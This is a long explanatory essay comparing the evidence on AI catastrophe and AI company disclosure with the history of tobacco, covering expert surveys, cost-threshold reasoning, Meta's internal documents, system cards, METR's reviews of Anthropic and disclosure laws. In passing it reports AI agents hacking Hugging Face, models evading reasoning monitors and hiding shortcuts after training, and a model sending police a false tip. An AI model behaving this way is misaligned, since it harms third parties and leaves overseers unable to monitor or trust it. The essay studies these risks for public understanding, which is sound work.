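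The evidence for the narrow claim that agents copy one another's cheating is in one respect better than the evidence on smoking was in 1964, because it comes from controlled experiments on the systems in question. Today's tests of whether future systems will work secretly against people are closer to the mouse experiments of 1953. Like those experiments, they show a real effect, but in a setting quite unlike the one people worry about.

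### What researchers expect

Katja Grace and her co-authors surveyed 1,580 AI researchers in 2024, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Alexander reports that more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or permanently strip people of most of their power. Seventy-two percent of the researchers said AI safety research deserved higher priority.

Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart published the previous round, a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for one version of the question. The mean was higher because a minority gave very high figures.

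The answers also depend on who responds. In the same study, people attending a debate at Harvard gave a median answer of between 40% and 60% to a similar question. People who choose to attend a debate about extinction are presumably more worried about it than most. A reader of the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* similarly complained that its organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain beliefs. Grace's surveys recruit from the field as a whole and are less open to this objection, but Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* attacked the 2023 round. Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate the surveys because they misunderstand the method.

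AI researchers gave much more optimistic answers in another large survey, which University College London ran in the summer of 2024. Of the 4,260 researchers questioned, 54% said that AI had more benefits than risks, and 9% said the reverse (Tech Brew, 2025). These results are compatible with the 2023 survey, because a researcher can expect AI to do more good than harm and still think there is a one-in-ten chance that it ends in disaster. In the 2023 survey, 59% of the researchers who were pessimistic overall still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

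Estimates by well-known individuals vary far more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yann LeCun at under 0.01%, Yoshua Bengio at 20% and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. Part of this spread arises because some people count only extinction and others include a permanent loss of human control, but differing definitions can't account for a nearly ten-thousand-fold difference.

In 1964, a panel of ten scientists, any of whom the Tobacco Institute could have rejected, agreed that smoking caused lung cancer in men. Researchers have reached no comparable agreement on the probability of an AI catastrophe. They are much closer to agreeing that the danger deserves more study, but surveys only record their opinions and don't add to the evidence behind them.

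### Why a catastrophe has no relative risk

A relative risk compares two rates. To calculate one, Doll and Hill needed many smokers, many non-smokers and enough deaths to count. Researchers can't do this for human extinction from AI, because there is no second civilisation without advanced AI to compare ours with, and nobody would survive to study the outcome. Most of Hill's considerations for judging causation also require observed cases, so a forecaster has to rely mainly on plausibility, coherence and analogy.

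A record without disasters is weak evidence about future risk. Casper and colleagues used the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which made nine safe flights. If each flight had carried a 28% chance of disaster, nine safe flights in a row would still happen about 5% of the time (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05), so the record could not rule out a very high risk. The years in which people have used AI without a catastrophe are even weaker evidence, because the next AI model will probably be more capable than the last, while Challenger was much the same machine on each flight.

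Forecasters have to reason from assumptions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* names three that matter: how AI develops, how hard it is to make AI systems do what people intend, and how institutions respond. Two experts could assign a probability to an outcome for each, assuming the earlier outcomes have happened.

| Step | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| Companies build AI far more capable than people | 90% | 50% |
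| They can't reliably control it | 50% | 10% |
| Governments and companies fail to prevent a catastrophe | 50% | 10% |
| All three happen | 22.5% | 0.5% |

None of these guesses is absurd, but multiplying them produces estimates that differ by a factor of 45. The two experts can disagree this much even if both are honest, well informed and not paid by anyone with a stake in the answer.

New evidence would bring the two experts together only slowly. If they agreed that the Hugging Face attack was three times as likely to happen in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not, Bayes' rule would move the first expert from 22.5% to about 47%, and the second from 0.5% to about 1.5%. With ten independent pieces of evidence of that strength, the odds would rise by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, and both would be more than 99% sure of catastrophe. Something like this happened with smoking,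 as the results of studies with different designs kept agreeing. AI researchers have few independent tests of their forecasts so far, and much of the available evidence fits more than one view of the future.

Individual experts are often unsure themselves. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collected forecasts on many questions about AI. About half of the total variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Somebody who says the probability of catastrophe is unknown is therefore describing the field accurately, whatever their motive.

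### When an uncertain forecast is enough

A government can have good reason to act on a danger it thinks is unlikely, because acting is worthwhile on average when the probability of harm exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would prevent.

If acting costs 1 and avoids a loss of 50, it is worthwhile when the probability of that loss is above 1/50, or 2%. At 5%, acting avoids an expected loss of 2.5, which is more than it costs. At 1%, it avoids only 0.5, so the government would do better to wait.

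The two experts in the table would disagree about this measure, since one puts the probability above its 2% threshold and the other below it. Both would support an equally effective measure that cost 0.1, which has a threshold of 0.2%, and both would reject one that cost 15, which has a threshold of 30%. Their disagreement about the probability matters only for measures whose threshold falls between their two estimates.

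The calculation also separates manufacturing doubt from wrongly opposing precautions, two accusations that people often confuse. A critic who calls an AI catastrophe unproven is right, and isn't manufacturing doubt by saying so. But the same critic may be wrong to oppose a precaution with little downside, because the case for it doesn't depend on proof. Smokers in 1953 faced a similar decision about whether to quit, though they had far better evidence.

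Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that almost nobody would accept a one-in-ten risk of disaster from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. The comparison is fair about how much risk people tolerate, but it leaves out that engineers can often estimate a plane's risk from flight records and tests of its parts, while the one-in-ten figure for AI is a judgement.

Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that such probabilities are not meaningful applies here too. A very large loss makes the problem worse, because it can make almost any sacrifice look worthwhile. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers, who is unsure how worried to be, reasons that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. The arithmetic is correct, since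 the world has more than eight billion people. But nobody can tell whether their research would reduce the risk by 0.1% or by a millionth of that, which would save about eight lives in expectation.

A legislator can work out how likely the harm must be to justify a particular measure, then ask whether the risk is clearly below that threshold. This is more useful than inventing a probability. If the threshold is 2%, opponents of the measure must either think the probability is lower or dispute the costs and benefits. Those who think it is lower are also making an estimate, with no better data than anyone else, and most of the researchers in the 2024 survey would disagree with it.

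The costs are also uncertain. In AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), the case against early rules is that they would sacrifice economic gains and give up strategic ground to China. If a measure that seems to cost 1 might cost 10, its threshold could be from 2% to 20%, a range wide enough to change many people's minds. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a Treasury official who rejected a pause "because the Chinese won't pause". If that is true, an American pause would avoid little of the loss and might even increase the danger by giving the lead to a less careful developer. The formula can account for this only if someone estimates how other countries would respond, which is about as hard as estimating the risk itself.

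People who worry about rivals don't necessarily dismiss the danger. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) describes a survey in which most national security experts put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to lead the world in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the issue, supported the survey.

### Decades for cigarettes, days for agents

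Lung cancer takes decades to develop, which helped the companies because cigarette sales could grow for years before most of the resulting deaths appeared. But the deaths came one at a time, so doctors could count them, compare groups and warn people who were still healthy. A smoker who believed the warning in 1964 could still quit and lower their risk. Waiting for better evidence led to many deaths, but it was still possible to act later.

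The Hugging Face attack went from the first message on the main board to control of outside servers in about three days. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking the company. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the outside investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The investigator may be wrong, but epidemiologists had no reason to fear that the first cluster of lung cancers would be the last one they could study.

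A loss of control over AI might also be impossible to reverse. Paul Christiano, a researcher who left OpenAI to found an AI safety nonprofit, now sees a "meaningful risk" of this "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. If so, waiting for proof carries a risk that the simple threshold leaves out. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 0.5% a year and the loss is again 50. Waiting four years for better evidence carries an expected loss of about 1 (4 × 0.005 × 50), the same as the loss from acting now. If the yearly risk rises as models improve, the expected loss from waiting is larger.

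One response is to prepare to slow down without yet doing so. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which argues that society "may need the option to buy time" and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI research. Developing these tools would presumably mean giving up much less than a pause would, so a lower probability of danger would justify it. The tools would reduce the risk only if governments and companies were willing to use them in time.

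Evidence about AI also goes out of date because the technology changes rapidly. The cigarettes British doctors smoked changed little between the start of Doll and Hill's study and its first results. University College London's survey was already dated when it appeared because, as Tech Brew noted, researchers had answered it before companies released models trained to reason at length. METR could not run new tests on the main model behind the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the model was no longer available, even to its own researchers.

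Speed also helps researchers in some ways. Vaid could repeat an experiment on thousands of agents without waiting decades for an outcome, and a company can change a faulty model much faster than a smoker's lungs recover. For harms that show up in tests, evidence on AI could accumulate faster than evidence on smoking did, if researchers keep testing new models and the results carry over to ordinary use.

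Some possible harms from AI would still develop slowly. If months of conversation with a chatbot damage some people's mental health, the cases will accumulate person by person, as lung cancers did. A cohort study of users would have to account for changes to the product, since someone who used the same chatbot for three years would probably talk to several different models. The company would have the most complete record of which models each person had used.

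## Whether AI companies hide what they know

The cigarette companies committed fraud by publicly denying what their senior staff had accepted in private. Outsiders can read a company's public statements, but they usually need a lawsuit, a leak or an invitation inside to learn what its staff believe. Among technology companies, the fullest evidence of this kind comes from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and most of it concerns social media rather than AI.

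### Meta's documents on teenagers

In 2023, 29 American states sued Meta, accusing it of deliberately designing features that addict children and hiding this from the public. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in August 2026. It ended about a week later, when Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add safety features to settle the claims of 47 states. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the deal came before Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify.

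In late October, a court filing in other litigation made public the notes of internal Meta meetings from March 2023. Staff had discussed Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist who blames social media for a decline in teenagers' mental health. Slashdot's *Meta Discussed 'Whisper Strategy' to Discredit Social Media Critic Jonathan Haidt* (2026), which quotes the Guardian's report, says the notes attribute a goal to "Curtiss", apparently Curtiss Cobb, then a vice president of research: "how do we get the academic community to disavow Haidt". The notes continue, "Can't co-opt them, so how do we enrage them". Staff wanted a "whisper strategy" rather than a loud one, so that the media would stop finding Haidt credible. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* confirms the goal from the same filing.

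Nobody has shown that Meta carried out the plan. Someone at the meetings hoped to "get Gellman to write a take-down piece", presumably meaning the statistician Andrew Gelman, who had criticised Haidt's research. *Meta Executives Met to ‘Get the Academic Community to Disavow’ Jonathan Haidt* (Heer, 2026) quotes Gelman as saying that nobody at the company had contacted him about Haidt. *Meta wilde wetenschappers tegen Jonathan Haidt opzetten* (De Bruyckere, 2026) notes that Gelman had once received research funding from Facebook. In *No one paid me to disagree with Jonathan Haidt*, boyd (2026), another of Haidt's critics, writes that many scholars who disagree with him knew nothing of the plan and that people now doubt their sincerity, so the plan has harmed honest critics even if Meta never used it.

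The notes also don't show that anyone at Meta thought Haidt was right. Many independent researchers thought he was wrong, and Meta's staff may have agreed with them. *Meta's Jonathan Haidt 'smear campaign' is Big Tech overreach* (Auerbach, 2026) adds that the people in the notes belonged to a research team, not to the company's top leadership. A secret campaign against a critic would be dishonest even if the critic were wrong, but it is poor evidence that the company privately accepted his claims.

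Meta's handling of its own research is better evidence. Cailin O'Connor, one of the philosophers who developed the propaganda model, summarised the new documents in *It’s now official, tech is the new tobacco* (2026). She says researchers at Meta were frustrated that its lawyers were stopping them from studying young people's mental health. One researcher asked whether the lawyers would approve a study that included only questions about "social support/positive outcomes". O'Connor has argued for the tobacco comparison in her academic work, so she is not neutral, but Law360 also reports that Meta rejected internal efforts to study the subject.

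Former employees had described something similar a year earlier. Cayce Savage, who had researched children's use of Meta's virtual reality products, said in written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that lawyers prevented some studies and edited others afterwards "to obscure findings". Meta replied that there was nothing controversial about lawyers advising researchers. Jason Sattizahn, another former researcher, told the committee that six whistleblowers had supplied thousands of pages of evidence.

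A study that Meta conducted with the survey firm Nielsen comes closest to the tobacco pattern. Tech Oversight (2025), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, republished a news report on a court filing that describes the research. People who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. According to the filing, Meta stopped the work and decided internally that the "existing media narrative" had tainted the results. A staff researcher insisted that the study showed a causal effect on social comparison. Another worried that Meta would resemble tobacco companies "knowing cigs were bad and then keeping that info to themselves", words that After Babel, Haidt's newsletter, also quotes.

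Meta denies suppressing the study and says it stopped the work because the method was flawed, according to TechCentral.ie. The objection is reasonable, because people who give up Facebook know they have done so, and those who have read that it is bad for them may report feeling better for that reason alone. But a researcher can publish a result along with its weaknesses and let readers judge it. Reuters reported an allegation in the same filing that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. If it did, its answer was incomplete, because it had at least some evidence.

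O'Connor also describes plans to work with the National Academies of Sciences, which advise the American government, on an assessment of social media and young people. Meta staff wanted to "get credit" for proposing it and to "greatly shape the nature of the questions". If they could not influence it enough, they would work with another group and make sure it did not evaluate features of Meta's products. This is close to distraction research, because even an honest committee cannot find fault with a feature it does not examine. The plans do not show that Meta shaped anything the Academies published.

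Meta accuses the plaintiffs' lawyers of using "cherry-picked quotes" and says it has listened to parents, researched the issues and made real changes. Before the Oakland trial, it called the states' claims "unsubstantiated" (GigaLaw's *Meta Calls State Claims in Addiction Trial 'Unsubstantiated'*). The settlement does not prove the claims, since a company may settle to avoid the risk of a larger verdict. But a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harm to a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child, and awarded her $6 million (Fortune, 2026). A New Mexico jury found that Meta had lied willfully on 26 occasions, though about privacy, hate speech and misinformation (Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*).

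Meta's files therefore contain plans to influence science and show that at least one researcher privately accepted a harm. They do not yet include a statement from a senior officer accepting a harm as plainly as Yeaman accepted that nicotine was addictive. Scientists still disagree about how much social media harms teenagers, whereas by 1964 they had reached a consensus that smoking causes lung cancer.

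### From social media to frontier AI

None of this shows what OpenAI or Anthropic knows, or that they are hiding it, since they are different companies with different products. Meta defended its platforms as safe, while the heads of several AI companies were publicly warning of extinction. But no court has yet released a comparable collection of a frontier AI company's internal messages, just as none had for most cigarette companies in 1985, so the lack of incriminating messages is weak evidence of honesty.

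The evidence about Meta's own AI chatbots is already disputed. In January 2026 Reuters reported from court documents that Zuckerberg had blocked limits on sexual conversations between the chatbots and minors. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, replied that, according to one of those documents, Zuckerberg wanted "explicit" conversations with young people blocked (Daring Fireball's *Meta’s Response to Reuters Report on ‘Romance AI Chatbots’ for Teenagers* (2026)). Benzinga quotes him as adding that Zuckerberg had also barred adults from creating romantic chatbots that posed as under 18. Both accounts could be partly right, if Zuckerberg forbade explicit conversations but resisted limits on milder ones. Both concern what he decided, and neither shows that he knew the chatbots were harming children.

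### What the frontier companies publish

The leading companies usually publish a system card with each major model, and these cards often include unwelcome findings. In its November 2026 card for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. That September, OpenAI had set up a process for reporting its models' misbehaviour.

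*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which Google published in October 2026, describes a mistake the company had made. During a training run, Google had accidentally included a model's written reasoning when penalizing it for taking shortcuts. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google could have kept quiet about this, since nobody outside the company was likely to discover it. The result is also useful to rivals, who could make the same mistake.

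A cigarette company is unlikely to have published either finding. But much of a system card's content is voluntary, and the company chooses which tests to run, which results to include and how to describe them. A reader of an alarming card can be fairly sure that the company didn't hide that particular problem, but can't tell from the card whether it left out a worse one. Only someone with access to the underlying records could check.

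### What METR saw at Anthropic

Anthropic has gone further than most companies in giving outsiders such access. METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, had already seen unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence in a later report clearly. But in May, METR concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research, partly because the report relied on a weak survey of staff. METR had seen five passages missing from the public version of that report.

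These reviews were not fully independent. Anthropic could have vetoed *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A veto matters even if a company never uses it, because a reviewer may soften a criticism to avoid losing the whole review.

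Over eleven weeks from August to October 2026, a METR team examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed about fifteen employees, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it did not have unrestricted access to internal systems. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

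METR could freely share its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence" that METR "found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The estimates in the published benchmark analysis range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, depending on the assumptions. Readers therefore have to take much of the case for "about twice" the old rate on trust, which METR acknowledged was far from ideal.

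*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details that could show other labs how to go faster. This reason is plausible, and it is also a safety reason for anyone worried about a race to build more powerful AI. But it is hard to test without seeing whether the redacted passages contain trade secrets or embarrassing information. METR did see them, and described much of the redacted evidence as open to several interpretations. By contrast, no outside reviewer saw the findings that Philip Morris chose not to release from its German laboratory.

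METR also compared Anthropic's August risk report with the private version. The difference between the two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

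| Date in 2026 | Statement about AI's effect on Anthropic's research |
|---|---|
| August, public report | AI makes research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". |
| August, private version | The central estimate is just under 2 and more likely too high than too low, but "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". |
| Early November, filing for a share sale | Anthropic "may imminently meet" its threshold. |
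| 5 November, METR's assessment | Models are probably improving about twice as fast as before. |
| 10 November, amended filing | Anthropic has met the threshold, because of the progress it expects rather than what it has observed. |

The public statement in August matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it was not plainly false, but it left out the admission that the true figure might be above 2, which was the point at issue. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models in question posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

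This is a real understatement, and a company has an obvious interest in not crossing its own warning threshold. But it is far from what the tobacco companies did. In September, between the report and METR's review, Amodei told the public that AI was increasingly building its successors and that this frightened him. A company trying to conceal the acceleration would presumably not have given it as the first reason for an industry-wide slowdown, or invited METR to measure it.

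### Late reports, departing staff and unreleased models

In July 2026 an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam. On 9 October Anthropic disclosed this and other unintended actions on real websites, and called their impact minimal. It also suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

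How bad the delay was depends on when Anthropic noticed the tip. If Anthropic took most of the two months to notice, it was monitoring its models poorly, but only the time after it noticed could count as concealment. The case also shows how little an outsider can learn alone. The police had the message and treated it as junk, and only Anthropic had the records to show that a model had sent it.

Employees are the other main source of information, and companies have sometimes paid them to keep quiet. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused. After the report, Altman said that the provision should never have existed and that OpenAI had not taken back anyone's shares. The company then released most former employees from the promise.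 In July 2024, McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, and said that people who had signed them were free to say so and to raise safety concerns.

Agreements not to criticise a former employer are common in American business, and a company can reasonably want to avoid public quarrels with people it has dismissed. But a promise never to criticise a company covers true criticism as well as false, and a person who must also keep the promise secret cannot explain their silence. These clauses are evidence that the company wanted to control what people said about it, but not that those people knew of any particular danger.

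Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

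If the report is accurate, the employees' private fears are worse than most of the public realised, but they are broadly consistent with their leaders' public warnings. To match the tobacco pattern, a company would have to tell regulators or customers that a particular model was under control while its managers knew it was not. No known document from a frontier AI company shows this. But the public depends on these companies even to learn that unreleased models exist. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on how it covers such models, but a periodic report can fall behind what a company is using internally.

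### What can force a company to disclose

Several laws and institutions can now extract information that a company would rather keep.

| Means | What it can bring out | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks, reports on new models and, within 15 days, reports of critical safety incidents | It covers only catastrophic risks, incident reports go to the state rather than the public, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. |
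| The EU's AI Act | Reports of serious incidents, and any documents the European Commission demands about a general-purpose model | The Commission keeps trade secrets confidential. |
| Whistleblower protection | Facts that a company has left out of its official reports | SB 53's protection covers mainly staff whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demands | Internal documents and executives' testimony | The agency normally keeps what it collects confidential unless it brings a case. |
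| Discovery in a lawsuit | Internal messages, test results and drafts | It is slow, lawyers can claim privilege, and a settlement can end it. |

SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Courts had to decide a similar question about tobacco companies, but California can raise it before anyone has died. The state still needs to find out what the company knew, though, and developers can redact trade secrets from what they publish. They must explain in general terms what they removed and keep the unredacted version for five years.

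The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so a false tip in a spam folder would not count. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would count only if it met another part of the definition, which covers models that deceive their developers in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The definition does not cover a chatbot's effect on one unhappy teenager.

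The FTC can pursue such cases because its power covers unfair or deceptive practices in general. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models. That warning is a kind of forced disclosure, because a company selling shares to the public can face fraud claims if it misleads investors about a serious risk.

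Discovery in lawsuits has revealed more about tobacco companies and Meta than any other source, and the same would probably be true of AI companies. The chatbot lawsuits and the states' suits against OpenAI could both produce internal documents. The main obstacle, as with tobacco, is lawyer-client privilege. O'Connor says that Meta copied its lawyers into risky correspondence to claim this privilege, and that the judge rejected the claim. After Babel reports that in a separate case in October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of Washington, D.C., applied an exception to the privilege for communications that further a crime or fraud. Courts rarely use this exception, because people need to be able to speak frankly to their lawyers.

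Discovery has become faster since the tobacco cases. Yeaman's memo became public after about thirty years, and the notes about Haidt after three and a half. But AI companies replace their models every few months, so even with the shorter delay, the truth about a model could come out long after the company had stopped using it.

### The incentive not to know

Lawsuits that expose a company's research can also discourage it from doing any. *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show* (Hughes and Swift, 2026) reports that in September 2021, while Meta was dealing with a leak of its internal research, Zuckerberg asked his senior managers whether the company should stop studying mental health harms to its users. Asking this is not the same as stopping, but the question was a natural one because critics were using Meta's own studies against it, which they could not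 have done if Meta had never carried out any.

In this invented example, a product has a 30% chance of harming its users. If it does and the company never studied it, lawsuits will cost the company $100 million. If the company studied the product but changed nothing, the cost will be $400 million, because jurors who read the study will punish the company. If the company studied the product and fixed it, the repair will cost $150 million and the remaining lawsuits $20 million. The table multiplies each cost by 30% and ignores the small cost of the study. The last column shows what changes if courts treat a company that failed to test as though it had known.

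| What the company does | Expected cost under the first rule | Expected cost if failing to test counts as knowing |
|---|---|---|
| Does not study the product | $30 million | $120 million |
| Studies it and fixes any harm | $51 million | $51 million |
| Studies it and changes nothing | $120 million | $120 million |

Under the first rule, a company spends the least by not learning about harms, even though that is worst for users. Under the second, it saves money by finding and fixing them. American law is somewhere between the two. Courts often hold manufacturers responsible for dangers they should have discovered, but punitive damages usually depend on what a company knew or consciously ignored.

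A company can also keep findings from the people who speak for it, who can then deny them sincerely. At the Oakland trial, the states showed jurors a 2023 chat in which Instagram employees complained that lawyers were removing critical information about teenagers' safety from material for Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram (MLex (2026)). The appeals judges in the tobacco case allowed courts to infer an officer's knowledge from a wider pattern, which limits the protection that such ignorance provides.

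Fines don't solve the problem if they are small enough to budget for. Fortune reports that jurors in Oakland also saw a passage from a Meta document on how the company responds to regulation: "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." A duty to test and report works better when the penalty for ignoring it is larger than what a company would lose by reporting bad results. Protecting companies that report promptly would help too, for example by not letting plaintiffs use the report itself as evidence of guilt. But that could also shield a company that reported a danger and then did nothing about it.

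AI developers have stronger reasons to test their products than cigarette companies had. They need to know what a model can do to sell it, and a model that cheats or breaks out of its test environment causes problems for its developer. They are most tempted to stay ignorant of slow harms to users, which don't make the product work any worse. Even on these harms, the record is mixed. In October 2025, two months after Adam Raine's parents sued it, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations each week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

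OpenAI did not have to publish that figure, and plaintiffs can now cite it to show that the company knew how many vulnerable people used its product. The figure is not evidence that the chatbot made any of them worse. Only a comparison with similar people who did not use the chatbot could show that, and a company that ran such a study would risk creating evidence for the lawsuits against it.
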